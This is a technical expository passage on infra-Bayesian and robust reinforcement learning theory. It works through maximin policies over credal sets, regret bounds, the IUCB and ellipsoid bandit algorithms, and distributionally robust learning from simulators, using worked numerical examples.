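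| Try B 20 times, then commit | about 690 | at least 485 | at least 485 | about 588 |
| Always play B | 700 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

The worst case under H1 is that B averages 0.7 throughout. The trials then earn 14, and the agent goes on to choose B 95% of the time. Under H2, the trials earn at least 2, compared with 10 from A. The chance of wrongly committing to B is at most 1.7%, which lowers the expected total by at most about 7 more.

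Under the union, the agent always plays A. No other policy can guarantee 500, because every pull of B loses reward if H2 is true. As in the earlier maximin example with arms S and N, the possible gain from B doesn't affect the choice.

Under the equal mixture, the agent prefers the trial because a gain of about 190 under H1 outweighs a loss of at most 15 under H2. The agent is still pessimistic about B, valuing it at 0.7 under H1 and 0.1 under H2, so a single pull of B is worth only 0.4 in the mixture, less than a pull of A. The agent tries B because the results will help it choose in the remaining 980 rounds.

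This trial is worthwhile even if the weights are unequal, as long as H1's weight is more than about 7%. With only 100 rounds, the weight would have to be more than about 31%, because the agent would have less time to use what it learned.

A more careful trial needs even less weight on H1, and 1% is enough to justify it. Suppose the agent plays B until failures outnumber successes by three, then switches to A for good. Each success on B earns 0.5 more than A would have, and each failure earns 0.5 less, so the agent never falls more than 1.5 behind what it would have earned from A alone. Under H1, it abandons B at most 8% of the time and still guarantees about 684.

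In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that a mixture can also be written as a single set. The set contains every distribution we can get by picking one distribution from each hypothesis and averaging them by prior weight. Each is a distribution over whole histories. If the agent kept only the range for B's next reward (0.4 to 0.6 in the equal mixture), it would lose the information that past rewards on B help predict later ones.

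### An update that keeps to the plan

The agent in this example chooses its whole policy at the start, but an agent that reconsiders after each observation may abandon its policy. In the earlier painted-coin example, an agent refused to sell a $100 bet on heads for $45 before looking at the coin, but agreed to sell afterwards.

This happens because the agent updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule and forgets the outcomes that didn't happen. A maximin plan often balances one outcome against another, so the agent needs to remember how much it stood to gain from the outcomes it has ruled out. Infra-Bayesian agents store this amount in an offset. Each member of the set is a pair: a probability distribution multiplied by a scale λ, and an offset b. Its value for a policy is

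λ × (expected reward) + b.

An agent with no observations yet starts with λ = 1 and b = 0. When it makes an observation, it updates every member as follows:

1. Multiply λ by the probability that this member gave to the observation.
2. Add to b the reward that this member expected from the outcomes now ruled out, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to the distribution itself.

A final step rescales the whole set, which does not affect the ranking of policies.

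Scaling without the offset would mislead a maximin agent. A distribution that gave the observation a probability of 1% would keep only 1% of its value and would look like the worst case just because it had predicted badly.

In the coin example, whichever of "X" and "not X" is true is on the heads side, and the probability q that X is true can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Every member of the set considered it 50% likely that the coin would land with "X" facing up. It does, so heads now has probability q. If "not X" had come up, heads would have had probability 1 − q. The agent planned to keep the bet in that case too, so the offset is 0.5 × 100(1 − q).

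| Choice after seeing "X" | Value for a given q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the bet | 50q + 50(1 − q) | $50 |
| Sell it for $45 | 22.5 + 50(1 − q) | $37.50 |

The agent keeps the bet, as it planned. The ordinary update leaves out the second term in each row, so keeping the bet looks bad when q is low. With the offset, a low q makes this branch worse and the other branch better by the same amount.

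The result depends on what the agent would have done in the other branch. If it had planned to sell there, the offset would be $22.50 for every q, and selling would now be better. As Kosoy told AXRP, the infra-Bayesian update therefore depends on the agent's rewards and policy, whereas Bayes' rule depends on neither. Kosoy also acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had earlier published an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form.

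With this update, an agent that plans to try B 20 times still prefers to finish the trial after a few failures, if continuing was part of the best plan. The agent also learns through the scales. A success on B multiplies the scale for H1 by between 0.7 and 0.9 and the scale for H2 by between 0.1 and 0.3, so H1 has more influence on later choices.

### What a patient agent can learn

The example has a fixed number of rounds and two hypotheses. To ask whether infra-Bayesian agents learn more generally, we need a benchmark that allows for ambiguity. For a partial hypothesis h, it is V_h, the maximin value that an agent could guarantee if it knew h was true. Regret is the amount by which a policy's worst-case average reward under h falls short of V_h, with later rewards discounted by γ. A set of hypotheses is learnable if there are policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that

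regret of π_γ under h → 0 as γ → 1

for every h in the set. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more patient and any fixed period of exploration matters less. The first 20 rounds account for 18% of the total weight when γ is 0.99 and 0.2% when it is 0.9999.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explanatory post, presents a proof that any set of bandit hypotheses of this kind is learnable. The agent mostly plays the arm with the highest average so far and tries the others less and less often, but never stops trying them. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees an average of 0.7 on some arm. Over enough pulls, the observed average on that arm will almost certainly be close to 0.7 or higher, whatever the opponent does. The opponent can make another arm look better for a while, but once that arm's average drops below 0.7, the agent switches, so the agent's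 own average can't stay much below 0.7.

This definition also shows what is wrong with the union in the A-and-B example. If we treat the union as one hypothesis, B's average can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9 and the maximin value is 0.5, so an agent that never tries B has no regret. If H1 and H2 are separate hypotheses, the benchmark under H1 is 0.7, and the same agent has a regret of 0.2 per round no matter how patient it is.

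The agent doesn't need a special rule for exploring. If a set of hypotheses is learnable and each has a positive prior weight, the policy that is best for the mixture learns them all as γ approaches 1. This policy has the lowest average regret, so its average must shrink to zero if any other policy's does. Its regret under a hypothesis with weight w is at most that average divided by w. If the average is 0.001 and H1 has a weight of 7%, the regret under H1 is at most about 0.014.

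At any fixed γ, the agent may still stop exploring too early, as an ordinary Bayesian agent can. Kosoy and others have also proved bounds on how fast regret grows in particular classes of problems.

It can make sense for an agent that can't assign probabilities to everything to weight partial hypotheses by how likely they are, because a partial hypothesis can be true even when every complete model the agent could write down is false. The weights also determine how much regret the agent tolerates under each hypothesis, and a designer can give more weight to simpler hypotheses.

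### Assuming the worst only of what cannot be learned

Kosoy argues that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. This is a reply to the objection that worst-case reasoning can seem absurd as a guide to action, since the worst case for almost anyone is to die of a stroke in the next few seconds. One of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and if the evidence supports that hypothesis, the agent will use that limit in its planning.

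Hopeless hypotheses also don't affect how the agent ranks policies in a mixture. Suppose we add a hypothesis H0, with a weight of 5%, under which neither arm gives any reward. H0 adds zero to the value of every policy, so the ranking stays the same. In a union, H0 would reduce the guaranteed total of every policy to zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another.

A hypothesis influences the agent's choices only to the extent that those choices make a difference under it. An agent that gives a 5% weight to an imminent meteor strike might call its parents, because that does little harm if no meteor comes, but it wouldn't abandon its other plans.

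The guarantees are still weaker than they look. The same explanatory post describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand but has no hypothesis about anything else. Suppose touching the stove adds a loss of 1 per round and the rest of the world could add anything from 0 to 10. The agent can guarantee a loss of no more than 10 per round by leaving the stove alone. If the rest of the world adds only 2, an agent that touches the stove in every round has a loss of 3, still far below the guaranteed maximum of 10. A policy of touching the stove whenever things go unexpectedly well can therefore have no regret under this hypothesis.

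A more detailed hypothesis solves the problem in this case. If the agent also has a hypothesis that limits the other costs to 2 per round, the benchmark falls to 2, and touching the stove has a regret of 1. Appel and Kosoy state the general principle that when several partial hypotheses are true at once, an agent with low regret under all of them earns at least roughly what the most favourable one guarantees. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore take advantage of a friendly environment, but only if one of its hypotheses describes how the environment is friendly.

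Hypotheses that cover every kind of good luck are hard to write. A limit on average costs, for example, must specify the period over which the average is taken. If the period is fixed at 100 rounds, a world whose good and bad spells keep getting longer will eventually break the limit. If the period grows with the agent's patience, the hypothesis changes as γ approaches 1, so the definition of learnability no longer applies.

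But a partial hypothesis doesn't have to match the environment exactly. Suppose bit n is 1 if n is square-free (not divisible by any square number above 1) and 0 otherwise. The agent loses a point for each 1 and for each bad action it chooses. A simple partial hypothesis sets every bit whose position is a multiple of 4 or 9 to 0 and leaves the others unspecified. In the long run, it allows at most 67 ones per 100 bits, while the true sequence has about 61. If a policy always chose the bad action after seeing the true pattern, the imagined opponent could produce that pattern, giving up about 6 ones per 100 bits but making the agent lose 100 points through bad actions. A policy with low regret under this hypothesis therefore can't behave that way. The post concludes that infra-Bayesianism improves on classical theory but that its general guarantees are still quite weak.

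### Pessimism for avoiding disasters

Learnability fails if an early mistake can be permanent, as in Hutter's example, where an agent must choose blindly between two actions and one is a trap. No policy has low regret both when the first action is the trap and when the second is, and infra-Bayesianism doesn't change this. The main result for environments with several states requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever the opponent does.

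This separates infra-Bayesianism from other proposals that use the same decision rule. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that also chooses policies by their worst case. When Cohen pointed out the similarity online, Kosoy replied that the two theories address different problems. Cohen and Hutter use pessimism to keep an agent out of traps and assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism drops that assumption but mostly sets aside the problem of traps. Cohen agreed that the results were very different, though the agents choose actions similarly. Kosoy thought it might be possible to merge the theories.

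So an infra-Bayesian agent is not automatically safe. With the mixture of H1 and H2, it tries B because the loss from a failed trial is small. If one pull of B could cause a disaster, the agent's choice would depend on the size of the loss and the weight of the hypothesis that allowed the disaster.

### The first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, which handles small problems with a single state. Its beliefs are a finite list of scaled distributions with offsets, which it can combine by mixture or union. As a check, they gave the agent a single ordinary prior and found that it behaved identically to a Bayesian agent on four bandit problems.

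In the first test of ambiguity, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chooses new probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, even if arm 1 would have given more reward for a long time. This is reasonable because past rewards don't help predict the next round, as with the urns that somebody keeps refilling.

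If arm 1's probability is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm. An agent that always played arm 1 could lose 0.5 per round. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The test shows that the agent can act on the ranges without a prior, but not that it does better than a sensible Bayesian.

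In the second, more revealing test, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world these are the only payoffs, but in a risky world the better-paying arm is a trap that occasionally gives −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this happens on 1% of pulls and that each run lasts 100 rounds, so the trap's average reward is about −9.3 per pull.

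The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary 50–50 prior over which arm pays more often, but it combines the safe and risky worlds in a union. The Bayesian agents, some greedy and others using Thompson sampling, instead give the risky worlds a definite weight.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Weight on risky worlds | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
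| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

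When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. This means that it played the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. The agent learns which arm gives a reward more often and uses this knowledge to avoid that arm.

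Aryal and colleagues describe this regret as the cost of leaving the risky worlds ambiguous. More specifically, it comes from combining the safe and risky worlds in a union. Once the agent knows which arm pays more often, that arm is worth 0.7 in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one, while the other arm is worth 0.3 in both. Under the union, the agent compares −9.3 with 0.3 and takes the worse arm, however rare the risky worlds are. In a mixture that gives the risky worlds a weight of w, the better-paying arm is worth

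0.7 − 10w,

which is higher than 0.3 as long as w is below 4%. With a weight of 1%, the agent would choose the better-paying arm.

A mixture with a 1% weight would turn this agent into the greedy Bayesian in the table, because the safe and risky worlds contain no other ambiguity. It would have the same low regret when most worlds are safe and the same high regret when most are risky. The experiment therefore compares a union with a mixture, and infra-Bayesianism allows both. A designer could also choose something in between, such as a credal set for the weight. If the weight could be anything from 1% to 3%, the better-paying arm would be worth at least 0.4, and the agent would still choose it.

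The union is easier to defend here than in the example with arms A and B, where the agent could find out which hypothesis was true while losing at most 1.5. Each pull of a trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, and there is a 37% chance that 100 pulls of a trapped arm produce no catastrophe. Learning whether the world is safe would be slow and involve large losses, and with only 100 rounds the agent would have little time to benefit.

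These experiments don't test whether an infra-Bayesian agent explores. In the trap problem, the agent picks the arm with the highest current worst-case value, without considering what it might learn. Such an agent would never try B in the example with arms A and B, even under the equal mixture, because the first pull of B is worth only 0.4 to it. The mixture gives an agent a reason to explore only if the agent plans ahead or follows a rule that has the same effect.

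## Algorithms that are optimistic about the hypothesis and pessimistic within it

Finding the best policy for a mixture of partial hypotheses is rarely practical, because it means planning for every sequence of observations the agent might see. The agent will also explore if it follows a simpler rule, which is to compute the maximin value of every hypothesis that still fits its data, pick the hypothesis with the highest value, and play the arm that achieves it. This agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves open.

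In the earlier example, arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B averages between 0.7 and 0.9 under H1, and between 0.1 and 0.3 under H2. The maximin value is 0.7 under H1 and 0.5 under H2, so the agent starts with H1 and plays B. With 1,000 rounds, it can drop H1 once B's observed average over n pulls is more than

√( ln(1000/0.05) / (2n) )

below 0.7. If B in fact averages 0.3, this takes about 31 pulls, and the agent loses about 6 units of reward compared with playing A throughout. If H1 is true, the agent wrongly drops it at most 5% of the time.

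The agent has to be pessimistic within the hypothesis, as adding an arm C to the example shows. Every hypothesis allows C to pay anything between 0 and 1. An agent that was also optimistic about C's payoff would expect 1 and play C. If C then paid 0 in every round, this would not contradict any hypothesis, so the agent would keep playing C and earn nothing. If the agent expects the worst payoff that a hypothesis allows, an average payoff below that over many rounds is evidence against the hypothesis.

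### Robust bandits and robust regret

Kosoy and Pathak use the name "robust bandit" for the game described earlier, in which an opponent picks each distribution from the chosen arm's credal set. The agent knows which hypotheses are possible, but not which one is true. Its robust regret over T rounds is

T·V* − expected total reward,

where V* is the maximin value of the true hypothesis. A bound on this regret has to hold against every opponent that obeys the true hypothesis. If the opponent is kinder than it has to be, the regret can be negative.

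The outcome can include more than the reward. Kosoy gives the example of a program that sets the traffic lights in a small town. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another from there to the cinema, and a through road crosses both. Each day the program chooses how long each light stays red, then observes how many trips people made on each road. Its goal is to minimise the total time drivers spend waiting.

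A hypothesis in this example consists of two numbers, the average traffic on the through road and the average total going to the beach and the cinema. It does not specify how people split between these two destinations. The split may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights, and it may change abruptly when a light setting passes some threshold. Ordinary bandit methods would require the split to be stable, while methods for adversarial linear bandits would require the waiting time to depend on the light settings in a regular way.

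Suppose each cycle of the lights lasts a minute, and the average traffic is 0.4 on the through road and 0.8 to the beach and cinema together. If one of the two leisure roads had a longer red light, the worst case would be that all the leisure traffic took that road. The maximin setting therefore treats them equally, giving each 30 seconds of red. If through traffic were only 0.1, each would get 12 seconds. The program can learn the two totals from its daily counts without having to predict how the leisure traffic will split.

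### IUCB

Kosoy's algorithm for such problems is called imprecise UCB, or IUCB. It starts with the full set of hypotheses and repeats the following cycle:

1. Find the remaining hypothesis with the highest maximin value, and its best arm.
2. Play that arm repeatedly and keep track of the average outcome.
3. Stop when the average is precise enough to shrink the set of hypotheses substantially.
4. Drop every hypothesis that fits the average too poorly.

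IUCB decides when to end a cycle by measuring how far the remaining hypotheses are from those that would fit the average outcome exactly. After τ rounds, the threshold for dropping a hypothesis is η/√τ, where η sets the level of confidence. The cycle ends when the furthest remaining hypothesis is at least 2(D + 1) times the threshold away, where D is the dimension of the hypothesis space. IUCB then drops every hypothesis beyond the threshold. If D is 3, each cycle therefore cuts the set to at most an eighth of its width in some direction.

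The regret bound depends on the agent learning something whenever it keeps getting less than V*. As long as the true hypothesis is still in the set, the chosen hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least V*. Suppose the average reward in a cycle is 0.1 below this guarantee. The average outcome must then lie outside what the chosen hypothesis allows, by a distance at least proportional to 0.1. The chosen hypothesis is therefore some distance from the hypotheses that fit the data, and the cycle soon ends. If the shortfall is half as large, the cycle can last about four times as long, so the total loss can be about twice as large. The same trade-off appears in ordinary UCB, where arms with small gaps take longer to rule out.

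Kosoy shows that the set can shrink only about D² times, ignoring logarithms, before the remaining hypotheses are so similar that choosing the wrong one hardly matters. Regret therefore grows as √T, as in an ordinary bandit. It grows only as the logarithm of T if there is a positive gap, which roughly means that the best arm's worst reward is always higher than any inferior arm's best reward.

The bound also depends on how precisely a hypothesis limits the outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis says that the average outcome lies on a certain line. A line that passes 0.99 from the centre crosses the disc along a chord about 0.28 long. If the line moves outward by 0.01, it touches the disc at only a single point. A tiny error about the hypothesis can therefore greatly change the worst case. Kosoy proves that any regret bound of this kind must get worse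 as the lines get closer to being tangent to the disc.

Hypotheses must also consist of equations about the average outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.8". Inequalities would be more natural in many problems, but they can make learning much slower. An average outcome narrows down the numbers in an unknown equation, but with an unknown inequality it may show only which side of a boundary it is on. Kosoy gives a family of problems with inequalities in D dimensions where the regret of every algorithm grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions this is T^0.9, which is hardly better than not learning at all. A short list of hypotheses with ranges, like H1 and H2, doesn't have this problem.

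### An ellipsoid that grows with each surprise

Kosoy's thesis did not cover how long IUCB takes to compute its choices. Kosoy and Pathak found a case in which an agent can both learn and compute quickly. In this case, the arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a list of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome.

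The first algorithm keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible and enlarges it when necessary, whereas IUCB rules out hypotheses. A guess that includes too few outcomes makes the agent optimistic, because the worst of a few outcomes is usually better than the worst of many. If the agent thinks an arm's average reward can only be 0.8 or 0.9, it values the arm at 0.8. If it then sees an average of 0.6, it adds 0.6 to the possibilities and values the arm at 0.6 from then on.

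To share what it learns between arms, the algorithm combines each arm x and outcome y into one list of numbers, (1, x, y). The combinations that satisfy the true equations lie in a flat subspace, like a line or plane through the origin. The algorithm represents its guess about this subspace as an ellipsoid, which starts as a tiny ball around the origin. It divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds and does the following in each block:

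1. If the guess includes no possible outcome for some arm, play that arm for the whole block.
2. Otherwise, play the arm whose worst guessed outcome gives the highest reward.
3. Average the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.

When an average falls outside the ellipsoid, the agent stretches its guess along a whole direction, which also changes what it expects from other arms. If the opponent never uses some of the outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, the agent never learns about them, but this does no harm because they never reduce its reward.

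The agent loses little in a block without a surprise. The block's average outcome is one the agent had already allowed for, so its average reward is at least the chosen arm's worst case, which was the highest worst case of any arm. The guess contains only points within about 1/√n of the true subspace, so this worst case is at least V* minus a multiple of 1/√n. Over all such blocks, the agent loses about T/√n.

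The agent might lose up to about n in a block with a surprise. But each surprise increases the ellipsoid's volume by more than 41%, and the volume can't grow indefinitely, so the number of surprises is at most proportional to the logarithm of n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the losses over a million rounds are as follows.

| Block length | Loss in blocks with a surprise | Loss in other blocks |
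|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 250,000 | 250,000 | 2,000 |

The total is lowest when the two losses are about equal, which happens when n is T^(2/3). The regret then also grows as T^(2/3).

### Ending a block early

The fixed blocks are wasteful, since a bad surprise can be obvious long before the end of a block. Kosoy and Pathak's second algorithm checks after every round. It measures how far an outcome is from the current guess by a number p, which is 1 on the surface of the ellipsoid and higher outside it. It then values each arm at the lowest figure that any outcome gives for

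reward + λ·p,

where λ is a positive number. The agent therefore takes every outcome into account, but outcomes far from its guess affect the value only if their rewards are very low.

A block ends when its number of rounds, multiplied by p for the average outcome so far, reaches 1. If p stays at 0.01, the block lasts 100 rounds, but it ends after one round if the first outcome has p above 1. The agent loses about λ in each block plus about 1/λ in each round, and the number of blocks again grows only logarithmically. Setting λ to √T makes the total loss grow as √T, ignoring logarithms. Over a million rounds, λ is 1,000 and both kinds of loss are around 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the fixed blocks.

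No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case of this problem. Kosoy and Pathak mostly proved the T^(2/3) bound themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve it to √T.

### Where computation becomes hard

Both algorithms have to find the arm with the best worst case, which is a maximisation with a minimisation inside it. Kosoy and Pathak use a standard duality argument to turn the inner minimisation into a maximisation. This gives a quadratic problem with a fixed number of constraints, regardless of how many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A known method solves such problems in polynomial time.

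Slightly more general versions are NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for them would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for three changes:

- The average outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball.
- The arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces, instead of a ball.
- The equations depend on the unknown numbers in a slightly more complicated way.

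The result for the simplex is the most restrictive in practice, because the possible probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. This case includes a doctor who records which of several symptoms each patient has. An algorithm may still do well on many such problems, since NP-hardness concerns the worst case.

In all three versions, planning is the difficult part. Even an agent that knew the true hypothesis would have trouble finding the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is still computationally hard, so a fast planner would not always make learning tractable.

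### A general measure of difficulty

Appel and Kosoy ask which sets of partial hypotheses an agent can learn, regardless of how much computation it needs. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which other researchers developed for ordinary hypotheses. It measures how much an agent might lose if its current estimate of the environment looks right but another hypothesis is true.

Suppose the agent estimates that A pays 0.5 and B averages 0.2. If it plays only A, its results can't distinguish this estimate from H1, which promises 0.7. It might therefore be falling short by 0.2 per round. If it plays B in 10% of rounds, its expected reward drops to 0.47, but its results may now be enough to rule out H1. Only H2 is left, which promises 0.5, so the possible shortfall is 0.03. The coefficient is the smallest shortfall that any such mix of arms can guarantee:

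min over mixes p of max over hypotheses M of [ V_M − expected reward of p under the estimate ].

The maximum covers only the hypotheses that playing the mix would not distinguish from the estimate. A hypothesis is indistinguishable if its squared distance from the estimate, averaged over the arms the agent plays, is at most a cut-off ε². On arm B, the squared Hellinger distance between the estimate and H1 is 0.136. If ε² is 0.0135, playing B 10% of the time is just enough to distinguish H1 from the estimate.

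Appel and Kosoy make the distance one-sided to suit partial hypotheses. An estimate of 0.8 for B is at distance zero from H1, because H1 allows an average of 0.8. They also soften the cut-off, so that a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts half as much. In the example, the agent would then play B about 26% of the time, and the coefficient would be about 0.15.

The coefficient almost determines what an agent can learn. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate well enough, regret grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. No algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

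### The optimism bound

An ordinary agent that predicts outcomes accurately also predicts its rewards accurately, but this doesn't necessarily hold for an agent that uses partial hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a true hypothesis under which an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. The arm actually yields 0.8, but the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so its measured error is zero, even though the agent overestimates its reward by 0.1 in every round.

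Their regret bound therefore includes a separate term, the optimism bound, which limits the total amount by which the agent overestimates its rewards. Apart from a small allowance for failure, the regret is at most

2T × (coefficient) + optimism bound.

To keep both kinds of error small, the algorithm computes the agent's predictions as prices in an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money, on average, if the hypothesis is true and the prices contradict it. Another, pessimistic bettor makes money when the prices overestimate the reward. The algorithm sets the prices so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can hold more than this total, which limits how much of either error can accumulate. With 1,000 hypotheses and a failure probability of 1%, the total squared error is at most about 12, however many rounds there are. The total overestimate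 of rewards over T rounds grows only as √T.

### Robust Markov decision processes

This theory also covers problems with several states. In a robust Markov decision process, each action in each state has a credal set over next states and rewards, and the opponent chooses from it at every step. Appel and Kosoy treat a whole episode as one round and the agent's policy for that episode as the arm.

Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and the total reward in an episode is at most about 1. Their algorithm's regret over T episodes is at most about

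H·√(S³AT),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Earlier work had a bound that grew as T^(2/3), and the new one is lower once T is above roughly S⁷A. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is 20 million episodes. If each episode has 10 steps, the new bound comes to about 0.014 per episode after a billion episodes.

Part of the proof replaces each full hypothesis with a much simpler one, which consists of a single recommended action in each state and a guarantee for that action only. The simpler hypothesis is true whenever the full one is, and low regret under it implies low regret under the full one. An agent can therefore learn to secure the maximin value without learning what its other actions do. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could have regret that grows as √T.

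### Taking advantage of a friendly environment

An agent with low regret can take advantage of a friendly environment because the regret bound applies to every partial hypothesis that is true. Suppose B's average is always 0.85, and the agent's hypotheses include three that say B averages at least 0.3, at least 0.6 and at least 0.8. All three are true. If the agent's regret under each is at most 200 over 10,000 rounds, it is guaranteed to earn at least 2,800, 5,800 and 7,800 respectively, and the last guarantee implies the other two.

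The agent starts with the most promising hypothesis and moves to a less promising one only when its results fall short, so it doesn't have to find out whether the environment is favorable.

The best fixed policy in hindsight would be a more demanding benchmark, but Appel and Kosoy note that it is too demanding for robust Markov decision processes in general, because in some of them regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length.

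### When the feared events never appear in training

In all these results, the agent learns in the same environment in which it earns its reward, so it loses nothing by not knowing about a harmful option that the opponent never uses. A robot may instead practise in a simulator and then work in a real building. The designer then wants a policy that does well in the worst environment within some distance of the simulator, but the robot sees data only from the simulator.

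Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that an agent can't always learn to act well in the real world by exploring a simulator. Suppose the simulated floor is always dry, but the real robot might start to slide in 10% of its 20-step runs. One of two actions, braking or steering, would save it, and the other would end its useful work. The robot never slides in the simulator, so no amount of exploration there can show which action is right. If it chooses at random, it loses on average about 1 of a possible 20 units of reward per run, even after a million practice runs. Lu and colleagues show that the regret of any algorithm can grow in proportion to ρHK, where K is the number of episodes, H is the number of steps in each, and ρ is how far the real transition probabilities may differ from the simulated ones.

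Optimism doesn't help, because no action in the simulator leads to the missing state. A designer who could place the simulated robot in a slide would solve the problem, as would a dataset that included slides.

Lu and colleagues also identify a condition that makes the problem solvable. There must be some state from which even the best policy earns nothing, such as a complete breakdown. The worst case is then always a breakdown instead of a slide, and the robot's choices after a breakdown don't matter, so it has nothing to learn about them. Under this condition, an algorithm that computes worst-case values and acts on optimistic estimates of them has regret that grows as √K. To get within ε of the best policy, it needs about

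min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SA / ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithms. For the 20-step robot with ρ = 0.1, this is half as many as for ordinary learning with ρ = 0. Preparing for a worse environment can therefore take less data, because the possible breakdown reduces the difference in value between good and bad states.

An event that is rare in training is easier to deal with than one that never occurs there. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty by how much more often the robot might visit a state after deployment than in training. If it slides in 10% of real runs but only 0.1% of simulated ones, the ratio is 100. This ratio resembles the coverage coefficient in offline learning. The paper's algorithm, ORBIT, adds an exploration bonus to a worst-case value, and no algorithm's regret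 can depend on the ratio more favorably. If the ratio has no limit, learning can become exponentially hard.

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) finds the same obstacle in games with several agents. Even when training includes every relevant state, the amount of data needed can grow with the number of joint actions, which is 1,024 for five agents with four actions each.

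### How much the guarantees are worth

An agent with low robust regret can still behave foolishly in a world that its hypotheses describe only vaguely. In the earlier hot-stove example, an agent could touch the stove whenever things went unexpectedly well and still have no regret. In a simpler case, there is a sequence of bits that the agent can't influence. The agent loses 10 points for each 1 and another point whenever it takes a bad action. Suppose it takes the bad action only until the bits stop alternating between 0 and 1.

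Each of the agent's hypotheses gives a range for the probability of a 1, and the opponent can choose any probability in that range in each round. If the range stops well short of 100%, the opponent can't keep the bits alternating for long, so the policy loses little. If the range goes up to 100%, the opponent could keep them alternating, but the agent would then lose only 6 points per round on average, whereas the opponent could make it lose 10 per round by producing only 1s. The policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis, even though it takes the bad action forever if the bits really do alternate.

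One reply is that this is a weakness of the guarantee, and that a sensible algorithm wouldn't behave this way. An agent like IUCB follows the best plan of some hypothesis that fits its data, so it would touch a hot stove only if such a hypothesis implied that touching it might help. This is a good reason to expect such algorithms to behave reasonably, but a regret bound alone doesn't prove that they will.

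Choosing the best policy for a mixture of hypotheses doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose the bits spell out a Morse code message promising 1,000 rounds of good results if the agent takes the bad action until round 1,000. When the promise fails, a new message promises even more. If such messages are likely only under hypotheses in which the promises come true, the agent may obey again and again. This failure requires a contrived prior. A prior that favoured simple hypotheses might avoid it, but nobody has shown that it would.

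A stricter standard could require the agent to keep doing what is best even after the opponent has been kinder than necessary. But if the agent doesn't know whether its actions affect what it sees, this standard still permits odd behaviour. After every good observation, the agent might take an action that slightly lowers its reward, because under some hypothesis that action causes more good observations. If the set of hypotheses is rich enough, touching the stove will always be useful under at least one of them, so an agent that never stops exploring may have to touch it occasionally.
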